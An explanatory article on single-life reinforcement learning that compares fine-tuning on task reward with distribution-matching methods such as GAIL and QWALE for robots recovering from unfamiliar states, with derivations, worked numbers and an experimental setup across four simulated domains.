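# Recovering from unfamiliar situations at deployment: matching past successful behaviour compared with maximising reward

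## What does it mean for an agent to recover from a situation it was not trained for?

In *You Only Live Once*, Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2022) studied what they call single-life reinforcement learning, in which an agent must finish a task once, in one long attempt, in surroundings that differ from the ones it practised in. In one of their four tasks, a simulated robot gripper learns to carry a mug across a table. The table runs from −2.8 to 2.8 in both directions, and in every practice run the mug starts at (2.5, 0), near the middle of the right-hand edge. After training, the gripper must do the same job with the mug starting at about (2.7, 1.5), further up that edge. Nobody will put the mug back or restart the run if the gripper fumbles.

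Recovery here means getting from an unfamiliar state back to a course that completes the task. An unfamiliar state is absent from the agent's recorded experience or very rare in it. An agent can recover without returning to states it knows, for example when a gripper finds a new route to the goal. Whether returning helps is an empirical question. Chen and colleagues argue that agents recover better when they are drawn towards the states of earlier successful behaviour than when they only maximise reward.

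### The parts of the problem

Reinforcement learning is machine learning in which an agent improves by trial and error. Its standard model is the Markov decision process. A state describes the situation at one moment, which for the gripper includes its own position, the mug's position, whether it holds the mug, and where the mug should go. An action is what the agent can do next, here a small move and a grip. The dynamics give the probability of each next state, given the present state and action. "Markov" means that earlier history does not change these probabilities. A reward function assigns a number to each state, and a starting distribution determines where runs begin. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, reduces later rewards by multiplying a reward t steps away by γ^t.

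A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value function, V(s), is the discounted reward the agent can expect from state s if it follows the policy. Q(s, a) is the same quantity if the agent first takes action a and then follows the policy. In practice, the agent works with learned estimates of both, which are least reliable where it has little experience.

Rewards can be sparse or dense. The mug task has a sparse reward, which is 1 when the mug is within 0.15 of its goal and 0 otherwise. In another of the four tasks, a simulated cheetah learns to run, and its reward is dense because every step yields the distance gained minus a small penalty for effort. The difference matters a great deal to an agent in trouble because distant rewards are heavily discounted. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Chen and colleagues use, a reward loses half its weight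 in 69 steps, and a reward of 1 that is 1,000 steps away adds only about 0.00004 to the value of the present state. When the reward is sparse, every state the agent observes before it first reaches the goal has a reward of zero.

### What can change

The agent trains in the source environment and must then perform in the target environment. The two environments can differ in several ways, and the four tasks cover three of them.

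A new starting state does not change the physics. In the moved-mug example, the gripper and the mug behave as before, and if the agent could get the mug to (2.5, 0), it would be back in a familiar situation.

A dynamics shift changes what happens when the agent acts. In one task, a point must travel from (0, 0) to (100, 0). In the target environment, wind adds between 0.8 and 0.9 to the point's vertical position at every step and subtracts 0.2 from its horizontal position. An action can move the point by at most 1 in each direction, so the wind's vertical push is nearly as large as the agent's biggest move. The old actions now lead to different places, even from familiar states. The running task probably also involves a dynamics shift, because the cheetah trained on open ground and now meets ten hurdles whose locations are not included in its state.

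Another kind of unfamiliar situation is a new combination of known tasks. Suppose a robot arm in a simulated kitchen has practised closing a microwave and closing a cabinet, always with only one of them open. In the target environment, both are open. Formally, this is another new starting state, since no recorded run begins with both doors open. It still deserves a separate name because the agent has practised each task but has no example of going on from one to the other.

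### What resets hide

An episode is one attempt at a task, and a reset is the return to a starting state afterwards. Resets take almost no effort in simulation, but on a real robot, according to *Leave no Trace* (2017), somebody has to restore the scene by hand or script a routine that does it. Ordinary training relies heavily on resets. *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (Sharma, Xu and colleagues, 2021) reports that typical benchmarks reset every 100 to 1,000 steps, which leaves the agent on its own for a few seconds to a few minutes, and that training can run through thousands or millions of attempts.

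They also show that one can write resets into the dynamics. With probability 1 − ε the next state follows the ordinary physics, and with probability ε the agent returns to a starting state. A reset then comes every 1/ε steps on average, so the usual benchmarks correspond to an ε between 0.001 and 0.01. Under these dynamics, an agent in ordinary training can get out of trouble by doing nothing. If the gripper knocks the mug into a corner, the mug will be back at (2.5, 0) within 1,000 steps whatever the gripper does.

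An agent trained with resets has a strong incentive to avoid bad states but little incentive to learn how to recover from them. Its records will also contain fewer bad states as its policy improves. Chen and colleagues hypothesise that standard algorithms struggle after deployment because resets spared them from ever needing to recover. In support of this, Sharma and colleagues found that when interventions became rare during training, standard methods, and even some designed for infrequent resets, often got stuck in one part of the state space. In a Stanford lecture, *Building Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Sharma (2023) compared gaps between resets of 1,000 to 100,000 steps and named two causes of failure: exploration carries the agent far from where it can learn anything useful, and the range of states it visits collapses. Both findings concern agents learning a task from the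 beginning, so an agent that already has a competent policy might fare differently.

### Three objectives

To compare agents that maximise reward with agents that return to known states, one needs a way to write down where an agent spends its time. The state distribution does this. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, a theory text unconnected with the single-life study, define it as

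d(s) = (1 − γ) Σ γ^t P(s_t = s),

where the sum runs over all time steps t = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and P(s_t = s) is the probability that the agent is in state s at step t. Each visit counts, and later visits count less. The weights γ^t add up to 1/(1 − γ), so the factor in front makes the whole distribution sum to 1. Take γ = 0.9 and an agent that starts in A, moves to B and then stays in C for good. Its distribution is 0.1 on A, 0.09 on B and 0.81 on C.

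Write d(s) for the distribution that the agent produces in the target environment and b(s) for the distribution of states in its recorded experience. Three ways of training an agent then look like this:

| Objective | What training does |
|---|---|
| Reward maximisation | Maximise Σ d(s) R(s), with R(s) the reward in state s |
| Behaviour cloning | Minimise Σ b(s) × (probability that the policy's action in s differs from the recorded one) |
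| Distribution matching | Minimise the distance between d and b |

Reward maximisation also fits this form, because the expected discounted reward equals 1/(1 − γ) times the average reward under the agent's distribution over states, an identity set out in *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020). A reward maximiser therefore also selects a distribution over states, and it ranks distributions with the same average reward equally. The mug's sparse reward R(s) is zero everywhere except at the goal, so a policy that leaves the mug beside its old starting point and one that pushes it into the far corner both score zero.

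A policy that maximised Σ d(s) R(s) would fetch the mug from anywhere on the table, so the objective itself is not flawed. But it is hard to find that policy during a single attempt, when every outcome so far has earned zero reward.

Behaviour cloning uses supervised learning to train a policy to output the recorded action for each recorded state. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, describe it as the dominant way to imitate from a fixed set of demonstrations. Its objective weights errors by b(s), which is fixed before the agent ever acts in the target environment, and does not include the agent's own distribution d. In a state where b(s) is zero, no action adds to the loss, so what the policy does there depends on how its neural network happens to extrapolate. Faced with the mug at (2.7, 1.5), a cloned gripper might well travel to (2.5, 0), close on empty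 air and move to the goal without the mug, and its objective would not penalise the failure.

In distribution matching, d does appear. While the mug sits at (2.7, 1.5), the agent's distribution has weight on states where b has none, and the mismatch shrinks only if the mug moves to somewhere it has been before. Moving it back therefore improves the agent's score well before any task reward arrives, which is why the idea is attractive for recovery. However, a gripper could also increase the overlap by returning the mug to its old starting point and leaving it there, which is one reason Chen and colleagues weight recorded states by their estimated Q-values.

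### How copying errors compound

The weakness of behaviour cloning appears even when the environment has not changed. Ordinary supervised learning assumes that test cases come from the same distribution as training cases. A cloned policy violates this assumption because its actions help determine which states it encounters next. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) traces awareness of this weakness to Pomerleau (1988), and the classic analysis is Ross and Bagnell's *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010).

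A small calculation shows what follows. Suppose that a cloned policy picks a wrong action with probability 0.001 in every recorded state, and that the task lasts 100 steps. If a wrong action spoils one step and the agent is then back on course, the expected number of bad steps is 100 × 0.001 = 0.1. Now suppose instead that a wrong action takes the agent somewhere the data never covered, and that every remaining step is bad. A slip at step 1 spoils 100 steps and a slip at step 50 spoils 51. In general, for error rate ε and length T, the expected number of bad steps is

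T − (1 − ε)(1 − (1 − ε)^T)/ε,

which comes to about 4.9 here. Double the task to 200 steps. With recovery the expected number of bad steps goes from 0.1 to 0.2. Without recovery it goes from 4.9 to 18.8, nearly four times as many.

That near-quadrupling is the quadratic growth that Ross and Bagnell identified. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates the bound. An error rate of ε on the expert's states can add as much as T²ε to the total cost over T steps, and on some problems the cost does grow that fast. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) attributes the quadratic growth to the "inability to get back on track once the learner makes a mistake".

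Ross and colleagues also prove a less severe bound, uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. This makes u close to a measure of recoverability. If the expert can get back to its usual states within a few steps, u stays small and the cost grows only in proportion to T. However, ε in this bound must be the error rate on the states the learner itself reaches, including those it reaches by mistake. Their algorithm, DAgger, trains for this by letting the learner act, asking the expert what it should have done in each state it reached, and retraining on the answers. That works well when an expert is available, but a robot alone in a collapsed building has no expert to ask.

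Later theory shows that copying an expert can scale better or worse with the length of the task than the quadratic result suggests. Foster and colleagues show that the number of demonstrations need only grow linearly with the length of the task if the copier trains with the logarithmic loss (a penalty on the probability it gave to the recorded action), the expert is deterministic and applies one rule at all time steps, and the copier's class of policies contains the expert's. For continuous actions, such as a robot's, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, construct cases in which any smooth, deterministic copier makes errors in execution that exceed its errors on the expert's data by a factor exponential in the length of the task, even though the system damps small disturbances by itself. More elaborate policies, such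 as ones that commit to several actions at a time, reduced the problem in their simulations. In theory, expert data that spreads widely enough over the state space also reduces it.

All these results assume that the agent acts in the environment where the demonstrations were recorded. If the environment changes, the copier is worse off, because it can end up in states the demonstrations don't cover without making a mistake. The gripper is in such a state at step zero, and the windblown point at step one. Chen and colleagues left cloning out of their main results table because it failed to complete the task in any of the four environments.

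### The single-life setting

The formal problem has two ingredients. The agent receives prior data, a fixed collection of recorded transitions from the source environment. It then enters a target environment with the same states, actions, reward function and discount factor, but with different dynamics, a different starting distribution, or both. It gets one trial, and the trial ends when it completes the task. The aim is to maximise

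J = Σ γ^t R(s_t)

over that trial, which may in principle last for ever. When the only reward is a 1 on success, the sum reduces to γ^τ, where τ is the step at which the agent succeeds, so maximising it means finishing as early as possible. No person helps and nothing resets. The agent may go on learning while it acts, and over tens of thousands of steps it has room to learn a good deal.

The prior data need not come from an expert. In the main experiments, Chen and colleagues use the last 50,000 transitions of a training run that they stopped before the policy became optimal, so the data mix good and mediocre behaviour. They describe only vaguely how similar the two environments must be, and concede that a precise condition is hard to write down. This gap matters because the performance of any method here depends heavily on how similar the environments are.

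Recovering from an unfamiliar situation takes only one success, whereas most related research aims for a policy that performs a task well repeatedly. Sharma gives the example of a delivery robot with a wheel stuck in a pothole, a situation it never encountered in training. Finishing the delivery matters more than learning a general technique for potholes. A rover stuck on Mars would have no one to pull it out.

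The setting also assumes that no mistake is permanent. In the paper's terms, there are no sink states (states the agent can never leave) other than success itself. Sharma and colleagues discuss the stricter property of reversibility, under which an agent can undo any transition. They give the example of a robot arm, fixed to its base, that violates this property by pushing an object out of reach, after which no sequence of actions will bring it back. Single-life agents need somewhat less than full reversibility, since success only has to stay possible from wherever they end up.

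Recovery can be possible but slow. In the wind task, an idle agent drifts upwards by about 0.85 units per step, so after 120 idle steps it is roughly 100 units off its line. Pushing downwards with full force, it regains only 0.1 to 0.2 units per step, so returning takes between 500 and 1,000 steps.

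## How does matching past behaviour give an agent a signal for recovery?

The point earns no task reward on its long way back against the wind. Distribution matching gives the agent another signal in the meantime, a bonus based on how closely its current state resembles the states in its prior data. The bonus comes from a discriminator, a classifier trained to tell these recorded states from the states the agent has visited since deployment. The agent earns more in states that the discriminator labels as recorded.

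Ho and Ermon (2016) introduced the technique in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (GAIL). They wanted an agent to imitate an expert from a few recordings, with no reward signal and no chance to ask the expert for more. Chen and colleagues adapted the technique for recovery as Q-weighted adversarial learning (QWALE).

### From classifier to bonus

GAIL trains two networks with opposed objectives. The discriminator D takes a state s and an action a and outputs a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the pair came from the recordings. The policy π chooses actions. In the notation of Chen and colleagues, the objective is

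min over π, max over D: E_prior[log D(s, a)] + E_π[log(1 − D(s, a))] − λH(π).

E_prior averages over recorded pairs, and E_π averages over pairs the policy produces. H(π) is the policy's entropy, a measure of how random its choices are, and λ sets how much that randomness counts. Ho and Ermon set λ to zero in all but one of their tasks. They also swap the two class labels, so D is high for the learner's own behaviour in their paper, but the method is the same.

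Take the maximisation over D first, with the policy held fixed. Write p_prior for the density of the recordings at some point and p_online for the density of the agent's own experience there. The part of the objective that involves D at that point is p_prior log D + p_online log(1 − D). Its derivative, p_prior/D − p_online/(1 − D), is zero when

D = p_prior / (p_prior + p_online).

This ideal discriminator outputs 0.5 where the two densities are equal and 0 where there are no recordings.

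Substituting the ideal D into the objective gives, apart from the entropy term, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two distributions minus 2 log 2 (all logarithms here are natural). As Ho and Ermon define it, this divergence adds up how far each distribution lies from the average of the two. It is 0 when they coincide and 2 log 2, about 1.39, when they do not overlap. A policy that minimises the objective therefore brings its own distribution closer to the recorded one. *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration* (2019) adds the condition that the discriminator must have unlimited capacity, so a small network gives a coarser measure of the difference.

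Now hold D fixed and let the policy improve. It has no influence on the recordings, so only the term E_π[log(1 − D)] matters to it. Making that term small is the same as making the average of −log(1 − D) large, which any reinforcement learning algorithm can do if it treats −log(1 − D) as a reward. With the ideal discriminator, this bonus is

−log(1 − D) = log(1 + p_prior/p_online).

GAIL alternates between the two problems. It runs the policy, takes a training step on D, takes a training step on the policy using the new bonus, and repeats.

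Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. On the harder ones it almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, whatever the size of the dataset, while behaviour cloning never got above 60% on a simulated humanoid. But Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) report in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that GAIL can need as many as 25 million steps in the environment to converge. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, a single life lasts at most 200,000 steps, so their agents start from pretrained networks and use an algorithm that learns more from each step.

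### What the bonus rewards

The bonus, log(1 + p_prior/p_online), depends only on the ratio of a state's density in the records to its density in the agent's own experience. It is log 11, or 2.40, when the state is ten times as dense in the records, 0.69 when the densities are equal, and about 0.10 when it is a tenth as dense in the records. A state that is common in the records therefore earns a large bonus, provided that the agent has not already spent much of its own time there.

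That proviso partly answers the worry that a gripper could park the mug at its old starting point. Suppose a small patch of the table holds 2% of the recorded mug positions. If the mug has spent 10 of the first 1,000 steps in the patch, or 1%, the ratio is 2 and the bonus is 1.10. If the gripper then leaves the mug there for the next 1,000 steps, the patch accounts for about half of the agent's experience and the bonus falls to 0.04. By then, the agent can earn a larger bonus in other recorded states.

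Strictly, p_online in GAIL should describe only the current policy, but QWALE compares the prior data with everything the agent has done since deployment. Kostrikov and colleagues made the same substitution in their variant of GAIL. They explain that reweighting old experience could correct for it, but found that the method worked well without the correction.

The formula is least helpful in unfamiliar states, where the agent most needs guidance. If no practice run had the mug near (2.7, 1.5), p_prior is zero there and so is the ideal bonus. If the records don't reach (2.7, 1.0) either, the bonus is also zero there, so the agent gets no reward for bringing the mug a third of the way back. The divergence has the same problem because it stays at 1.39 until the two distributions overlap, no matter how close they get. With an ideal discriminator, an agent in states unlike any in the records would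 have no more guidance than one following a sparse task reward.

The slope that leads back to familiar states exists because a trained discriminator is much smoother than the ideal one. Chen and colleagues use a small network with one hidden layer of 128 units, whose output tends to change gradually between the recorded states and the new ones. They also train it with mixup, which blends pairs of training examples and blends their labels in the same proportion. Suppose the recorded position of a mug is at height 0 and its current position is at height 1.5. A blend that is two-thirds recorded lies at height 0.5 and has the label 2/3, while one that is one-third recorded lies at height 1.0 and has the label 1/3. A discriminator that reproduced these labels would give a bonus of nearly zero at height 1.5, 0.41 at 1.0 and 1.10 at 0.5, so the bonus would rise towards the recorded position. The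 real network fits many such pairs at once, so its slope will be less regular.

Chen and colleagues use mixup for a more modest reason, to make the discriminator less brittle. But if the argument above is right, recovery depends a good deal on the discriminator's smoothness, and nothing in the objective ensures that the slope follows a route the agent can take.

The choice of bonus also affects the slope. Chen and colleagues prefer −log(1 − D) to the common alternative, log D, because it makes training more stable, but it gives a much weaker signal when the agent is far from familiar states. If D rises from 0.001 to 0.01 as the agent comes part of the way back, −log(1 − D) rises by 0.009, while log D rises by 2.3.

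### States alone, or states and actions

The original discriminator takes both the state and the action as input. This is reasonable when the dynamics have not changed, because the recorded action is still a good guide to what to do, but after a dynamics shift the discriminator can reward the wrong action.

Suppose the point in the wind is on its line at (0, 0). In the source environment, a good action is (1, 0), straight towards the goal. In the target environment, the wind pushes the point to about (0.8, 0.85) when it takes the same action, so the agent must choose something like (1, −0.85) to stay on the line. The records of past behaviour contain (1, 0) but nothing close to (1, −0.85), so a discriminator that takes actions as input rewards the agent for the action that takes it off course. A discriminator that takes only states rewards the agent for being on the line, and the agent can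 learn which actions keep it there. Chen and colleagues give QWALE a state-only discriminator for this reason, and they run GAIL both with states only (GAIL-s) and with states and actions (GAIL-sa).

*Imitation Learning from Observations by Minimizing Inverse Dynamics Disagreement* (2019) shows that matching pairs of successive states, without the actions, is equivalent to matching states and actions if different actions from the same state always lead to different next states, because the next state then reveals the action. The equivalence assumes that the expert and the learner act under the same dynamics, so it fails in the wind, where the same two successive states imply a different action.

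The discriminator in QWALE has even less information, since its input is a single state rather than a pair. A single state may not show which way the agent is moving; in the mug task, for instance, it includes no velocities. A gripper that carried the mug backwards along a recorded path, from the goal to the start, would pass through the same states as one that carried it forwards, and plain GAIL-s would give both the same reward. This is a serious weakness for an agent that needs to finish once, as soon as possible.

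### Weighting the records by their value

The mixed quality of the prior data is another reason to be selective. GAIL assumes that the recordings come from an expert, but matching all of these data equally would reproduce the mistakes too. Chen and colleagues want the agent to seek states that resemble the best ones in the data, so they replace the target distribution.

The method starts from a compromise between reward and familiarity. Let ρ_β(s, a) be the distribution of states and actions in the prior data. The goal is to find the distribution ρ with the highest average reward among those that some policy could produce, subject to KL(ρ‖ρ_β) ≤ ε. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far ρ departs from ρ_β, and ε is the largest departure allowed.

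Relative entropy policy search, a method from 2010, supplies the solution. To see where it comes from, attach a price η to each unit of departure and maximise Σ ρ r − η KL(ρ‖ρ_β). If ρ could be any distribution at all, setting the derivative to zero would give ρ proportional to ρ_β exp(r/η), which is the old data reweighted towards high reward. The requirement that some policy must be able to produce ρ brings in the future, and Q(s, a) − V(s) takes the place of the immediate reward r. With η equal to 1, this yields the formula that Chen and colleagues use:

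ρ_target(s, a) ∝ ρ_β(s, a) exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)).

QWALE is then GAIL with ρ_target in place of the expert's distribution. It requires no new recordings, because weighting each recorded pair by exp(Q − V) when training the discriminator simulates sampling from ρ_target.

The practical algorithm departs from this derivation by dropping V(s) and using the weight exp(Q(s, a) − b), where b is a single number shared by all recorded states at any given moment (unrelated to the distribution b(s) in the previous section). Chen and colleagues present this as an implementation choice with a precedent in earlier work, but it changes what the weights mean. Q − V measures how much better an action is than the policy's usual choice in the same state. Along the path of an optimal, deterministic policy it is zero everywhere, so every state on the path would get the same weight, and the agent would have no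 more reason to be near the end of the path than near its beginning. Q on its own rises as the agent approaches the goal. The pull towards the goal, the method's main selling point, therefore comes from dropping V, which the derivation does not justify. The weighting may still be a good idea, but its support comes from intuition and the experiments.

The loss that the discriminator minimises is

L = −E_prior[exp(Q(s, a) − b) log D(s)] − E_online[log(1 − D(s))].

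The earlier calculation still holds with w p_prior in place of p_prior, where w is the average weight of the records in that state. The ideal bonus becomes log(1 + w p_prior/p_online).

Chen and colleagues rescale the Q-values to run from 0 to 1. Suppose three recorded states have rescaled values of 0, 0.5 and 1, b is 0.5, and the records and the agent's own experience are equally dense in all three.

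| Rescaled Q | Weight exp(Q − 0.5) | Bonus in QWALE | Bonus in plain GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 1.65 | 0.97 | 0.69 |

Plain GAIL gives all three states the same reward. QWALE gives the best state about twice as much reward per step as the worst. If Q comes from a competent policy in the mug task, a value of 0.5 corresponds to a state about 69 steps from success, so the values in the column rise as the agent moves along the old route towards success.

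The slope is gentle, however, because the rescaled values span a range of 1, so the largest weight is never more than e, or 2.72, times the smallest. Differences in density can easily outweigh that. All the practice runs began with the mug in the same place, so the records are probably concentrated there. If the starting point had a value of 0.5 and the records covered it twice as densely as the goal, the reward there would be log 3, or 1.10, compared with 0.97 at the goal. The goal would give the higher reward only after the agent had spent some time at the start.

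QWALE sets b to the Q-value of the agent's current state and action. The three bonuses in the table become 0.69, 0.97 and 1.31 if the agent is in a poor state and b is 0, and 0.31, 0.47 and 0.69 if it is in an excellent state and b is 1. Chen and colleagues describe b as a baseline that captures the agent's progress so far, so that recorded states worse than the current one get small weights. Changing b multiplies every weight by the same factor, so it never changes the ranking of the recorded states. Chen and colleagues also say that b in effect adds a constant to the reward. This would be exact for a bonus of log D − log(1 − D), but it is only approximate for −log(1 − D), and the approximation is poor when the bonus is small.

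QWALE computes its weights with a frozen copy of the Q-function learned in the source environment. It evaluates that copy mainly on recorded states and actions, where the estimates should be most reliable. An agent that simply follows a pretrained value function must evaluate it in the unfamiliar state, where it may be badly wrong. QWALE evaluates the frozen copy at the current state only to compute b, and an error there makes all the bonuses larger or smaller without changing how the recorded states rank against each other. A change in the dynamics, such as wind, makes the old Q-values wrong as forecasts, but they can still rank the recorded states correctly, because a point that has covered 80 of the 100 units is still closer to finishing than one that has covered 20.

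### The algorithm

QWALE needs the prior data and a pretrained Q-function, and it can also use a pretrained policy. It starts the trial with an empty store for new experience and an untrained discriminator. Until the task is complete, it repeats these steps:

1. Choose an action from the current policy, carry it out, and observe the task reward and the next state.
2. Add the transition to the store of new experience.
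3. Take one gradient step on the discriminator, using the weighted loss.
4. Compute the modified reward r′(s) = r(s) − log(1 − D(s)), which is the task reward plus the bonus.
5. Update the Q-function and the policy on old and new transitions together, with r′ as the reward.

During the first 1,000 steps the agent only collects experience, and updates begin after that.

Step 5 uses soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for continuous actions. SAC trains a policy (the actor) and a Q-function (the critic) together, and it encourages the policy to keep its actions varied as well as to get high reward. It can also learn from transitions that another policy produced, so the agent can keep using its prior data throughout the trial.

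This reuse also guides the agent, because Chen and colleagues apply the modified reward to the old transitions too, so the critic learns that familiar states yield high reward before the agent has returned to any of them. But the old transitions also reflect the old physics. Each update samples 256 transitions from the combined store, which starts with 50,000 old ones, so after 1,000 steps a typical batch contains about five from the target environment. Old and new transitions become equally common only after 50,000 steps. This does no harm when a mug has been moved, but in the wind most of the data the critic learns from at first is out of date.

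Chen and colleagues make an unusual change to the critic's update in all the methods they test. Normally, the target for Q(s, a) is the reward plus γ times the Q-value of what comes next, which is called bootstrapping. Errors can compound through bootstrapping over a trial of hundreds of thousands of steps, so at every hundredth step the target is the reward alone. The step number is not part of the state, so the critic cannot distinguish these transitions from the others and learns an average. If the change affects one transition in a hundred, roughly at random, the average is equivalent to using a discount factor of 0.99 × 0.99, or about 0.98. A reward then loses half its weight in about 34 steps instead of 69. Distant rewards therefore count for even less, which makes guidance at every step more useful.

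Removing the logarithmic term from step 4 leaves SAC fine-tuned on the task reward, which is the main baseline in the experiments. Chen and colleagues describe QWALE as a "reward-driven RL algorithm". The experiments therefore compare reward alone with reward plus matching, and adding the two signals creates a separate difficulty.

### What keeps the agent from lingering?

The mug task gives its reward of 1 only once, when the trial ends, whereas an agent whose states match the records receives a bonus of 0.69 at each step. If it could receive that bonus forever, the total at γ = 0.99 would be about 69. On these figures, an agent one step from the goal should stay where it is, and finishing would be better only if the bonus were below about 0.01 per step. The cut in bootstrapping reduces the total to about 35, which is still far more than the reward for finishing.

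Kostrikov and colleagues identified this problem in GAIL. Its reward, −log(1 − D), is never negative, so an extra step can never lower the total, whatever the discriminator has learned. In their example, an expert goes from a start state through a middle state to a goal, while a looping policy returns from the middle to the start once before going on to the goal. With an ideal discriminator trained on these two, the step from start to middle has D = 0.5 and a reward of 0.69, the final step has D = 2/3 and a reward of 1.10, and the step backwards has a reward of zero. At γ = 0.99, the total discounted reward is 1.78 for the expert's route and 2.44 for the loop. The expert's route would score higher only if the reward for the first step were less than about 2% of the reward for the last.

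Their experiments show that the bias can help or hurt. In Hopper, a task where a one-legged robot receives reward for staying upright, they replaced the discriminator with a constant output of 0.5. The agent still reached about a third of the expert's score without any demonstrations, because receiving a bonus at every step was enough to make it avoid falling. In two tasks where a robot arm had to reach or push a block as quickly as possible, the same form of bonus failed completely, even with 600 human demonstrations. They fix this by treating the end of an episode as a separate state and having the discriminator assign it a bonus like any other. Since expert runs end in that state, finishing no longer cuts off the agent's reward. Their full method, which also uses log D − log(1 − D) as the reward, learned the block tasks quickly.

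QWALE, as Chen and colleagues describe it, has no such step, but its agents may still finish the task for several reasons. The bonus is highest in states that are common in the records and rare in the current trial. The goal is an extreme case, because successful practice runs reached it and the agent has not yet done so in this trial. The weights also favour the goal, because it has the highest value. The agent has little chance to learn that success will stop the bonuses, because the first success ends the trial. In ordinary training it would see thousands of endings and could learn to avoid them. SAC also keeps the agent's actions varied, so an agent that stays within a few steps of the goal is likely to reach it by chance.

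For these reasons, lingering plausibly slows a single-life agent without stopping it altogether. Chen and colleagues report no comparison between different forms of the bonus, so the size of the delay is unknown. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that adding the same constant to every reward can change the best policy when episodes can end. The baseline b, which adjusts the general level of the bonus, can therefore affect which policy is best. In QWALE it probably helps, because b rises as the agent makes progress and so makes loitering near the goal less rewarding.

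Researchers have known for decades that extra rewards can backfire in this way. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on the theory of the problem, quotes an experiment from 1998 in which a simulated bicycle earned a reward for driving towards a goal and no penalty for driving away. It learned to ride in circles near its starting point. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) worked out, in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, how to avoid this. One chooses a function Φ, called a potential, that gives a number to each state, and pays the agent for the change in potential when it moves from s to s′:

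F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Along any path, the discounted Φ terms in the added reward cancel except at the two ends, so an agent gains nothing by going in a circle. The optimal Q-values under the new reward equal the old ones minus Φ(s). Since Φ(s) is the same for every action available in s, the best action stays the same. Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other addition (beyond rescaling the reward) may change the best policy. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises all the reward changes that leave the best policies intact.

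The bonus in QWALE rewards the agent for being in a state, not for the change between two states, so it lacks this form. Using the bonus as the potential would convert it to this form. With the numbers from the table, moving from the worst state to the best would then add 0.49 to the reward, moving back would subtract 0.50, and staying in the best state would subtract 0.01 per step, so the agent would no longer gain by lingering there.

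The conversion has drawbacks, though. Müller and Kudenko stress that the guarantee fails unless the potential is zero where an episode ends. An agent that finishes from the best state in the table would therefore lose its potential of 0.97 as it received the task reward of 1, for a net gain of 0.03. Finishing would still be the best policy, but an agent learning on the spot would get little reward for finishing. The guarantee also concerns the best policy, which an agent may never learn in its only attempt.

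Potential-based shaping may have a further drawback. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that a learner given potential-based shaping rewards makes the same updates as one that gets no shaping rewards but starts with the potential added to its initial Q-values. The result assumes a fixed potential and holds only loosely for neural networks, but it implies that using the source environment's value function as the potential would be much like starting from a pretrained critic, which the fine-tuned SAC agent already does. Those starting values fade as the agent learns from a long run of zero rewards. QWALE's bonus breaks Ng and colleagues' condition, but the agent keeps receiving it throughout the trial.

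## What happened when the two approaches were tested on new positions, wind, hurdles and task combinations?

A bonus that lasts for the whole trial could bring a lost agent back or keep it from finishing, and it is not clear from theory which effect is larger. Chen and colleagues ran each of five methods ten times in each of four simulated domains. QWALE completed the task in 35 of its 40 runs, plain matching to recorded states in 26, and SAC fine-tuned on the task reward alone in 19.

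### The four domains

In every domain, Chen and colleagues used the last 50,000 transitions of unfinished training in the source environment as prior data, then changed one thing for the test.

| Domain | Task | Change at deployment | Task reward | Practice steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop | Carry a mug to a marked spot | The mug starts about 1.5 units further along the table's edge | Sparse | 350,000 |
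| Pointmass | Travel from (0, 0) to (100, 0) | Wind adds 0.8 to 0.9 to the height and subtracts 0.2 from the forward position at each step | Sparse | 350,000 |
| HalfCheetah | Run forwards | Ten hurdles stand in the way | Dense | 150,000 |
| Kitchen | Close a microwave and a hinged cabinet | Both are open, whereas practice runs had only one open | Dense | 950,000 |

Tabletop comes from the benchmark that Sharma and colleagues built for learning without resets. In the single-life trial, the mug starts near (2.7, 1.5) or (2.7, −1.5), with a random shift of up to 0.15 in each direction. The agent has never had to fetch the mug from either place. It does know the destinations, because the trial uses two of the four goal positions from the practice runs, both on the far side of the table. It also needs no new grasping skill, because the gripper attaches to the mug automatically when it comes close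 enough.

The Pointmass arena extends 100 units to either side of the start and 200 units above and below it. The trial ends when the point comes within 2 units of the goal. A point that stayed exactly on course would advance 0.8 units per step against the wind and arrive in about 123 steps.

HalfCheetah is a two-legged runner that moves in a vertical plane. Chen and colleagues modified it so that a cheetah on its back can get up, though with difficulty. The hurdles are between 7 and 260 units from the start, and the trial ends at 300. The state consists of 18 joint positions and velocities. The standard version has 17 because it leaves out the horizontal position, so this one probably includes it. If so, the agent could learn during the trial where the hurdles are, even though its state doesn't describe them.

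In Kitchen, a simulated Franka robot arm must close both doors. Its reward depends on how far each door is from closed and how far the arm is from its target position, so every useful movement immediately affects the reward.

### What the agents had in common

All five methods each began the trial with a policy and value function from the source environment and the prior data already in memory, and all continued learning with SAC. Fine-tuned SAC used only the task reward. GAIL-s added the bonus for matching states, GAIL-sa added the bonus for matching states and actions, and QWALE added the value-weighted matching bonus.

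The last method, SAC-RND, added a bonus for novelty using random network distillation (RND). In RND, one network learns to predict the output of a second, fixed network with random weights. Its error is large in states the agent has rarely visited, and the agent receives that error as extra reward. SAC-RND is a useful control because, like the matching methods, it gives the agent a signal at every step, but it doesn't encourage the agent to return to past behaviour. If SAC-RND did as well as the matching methods, the benefit of matching might come only from making the agent move around more.

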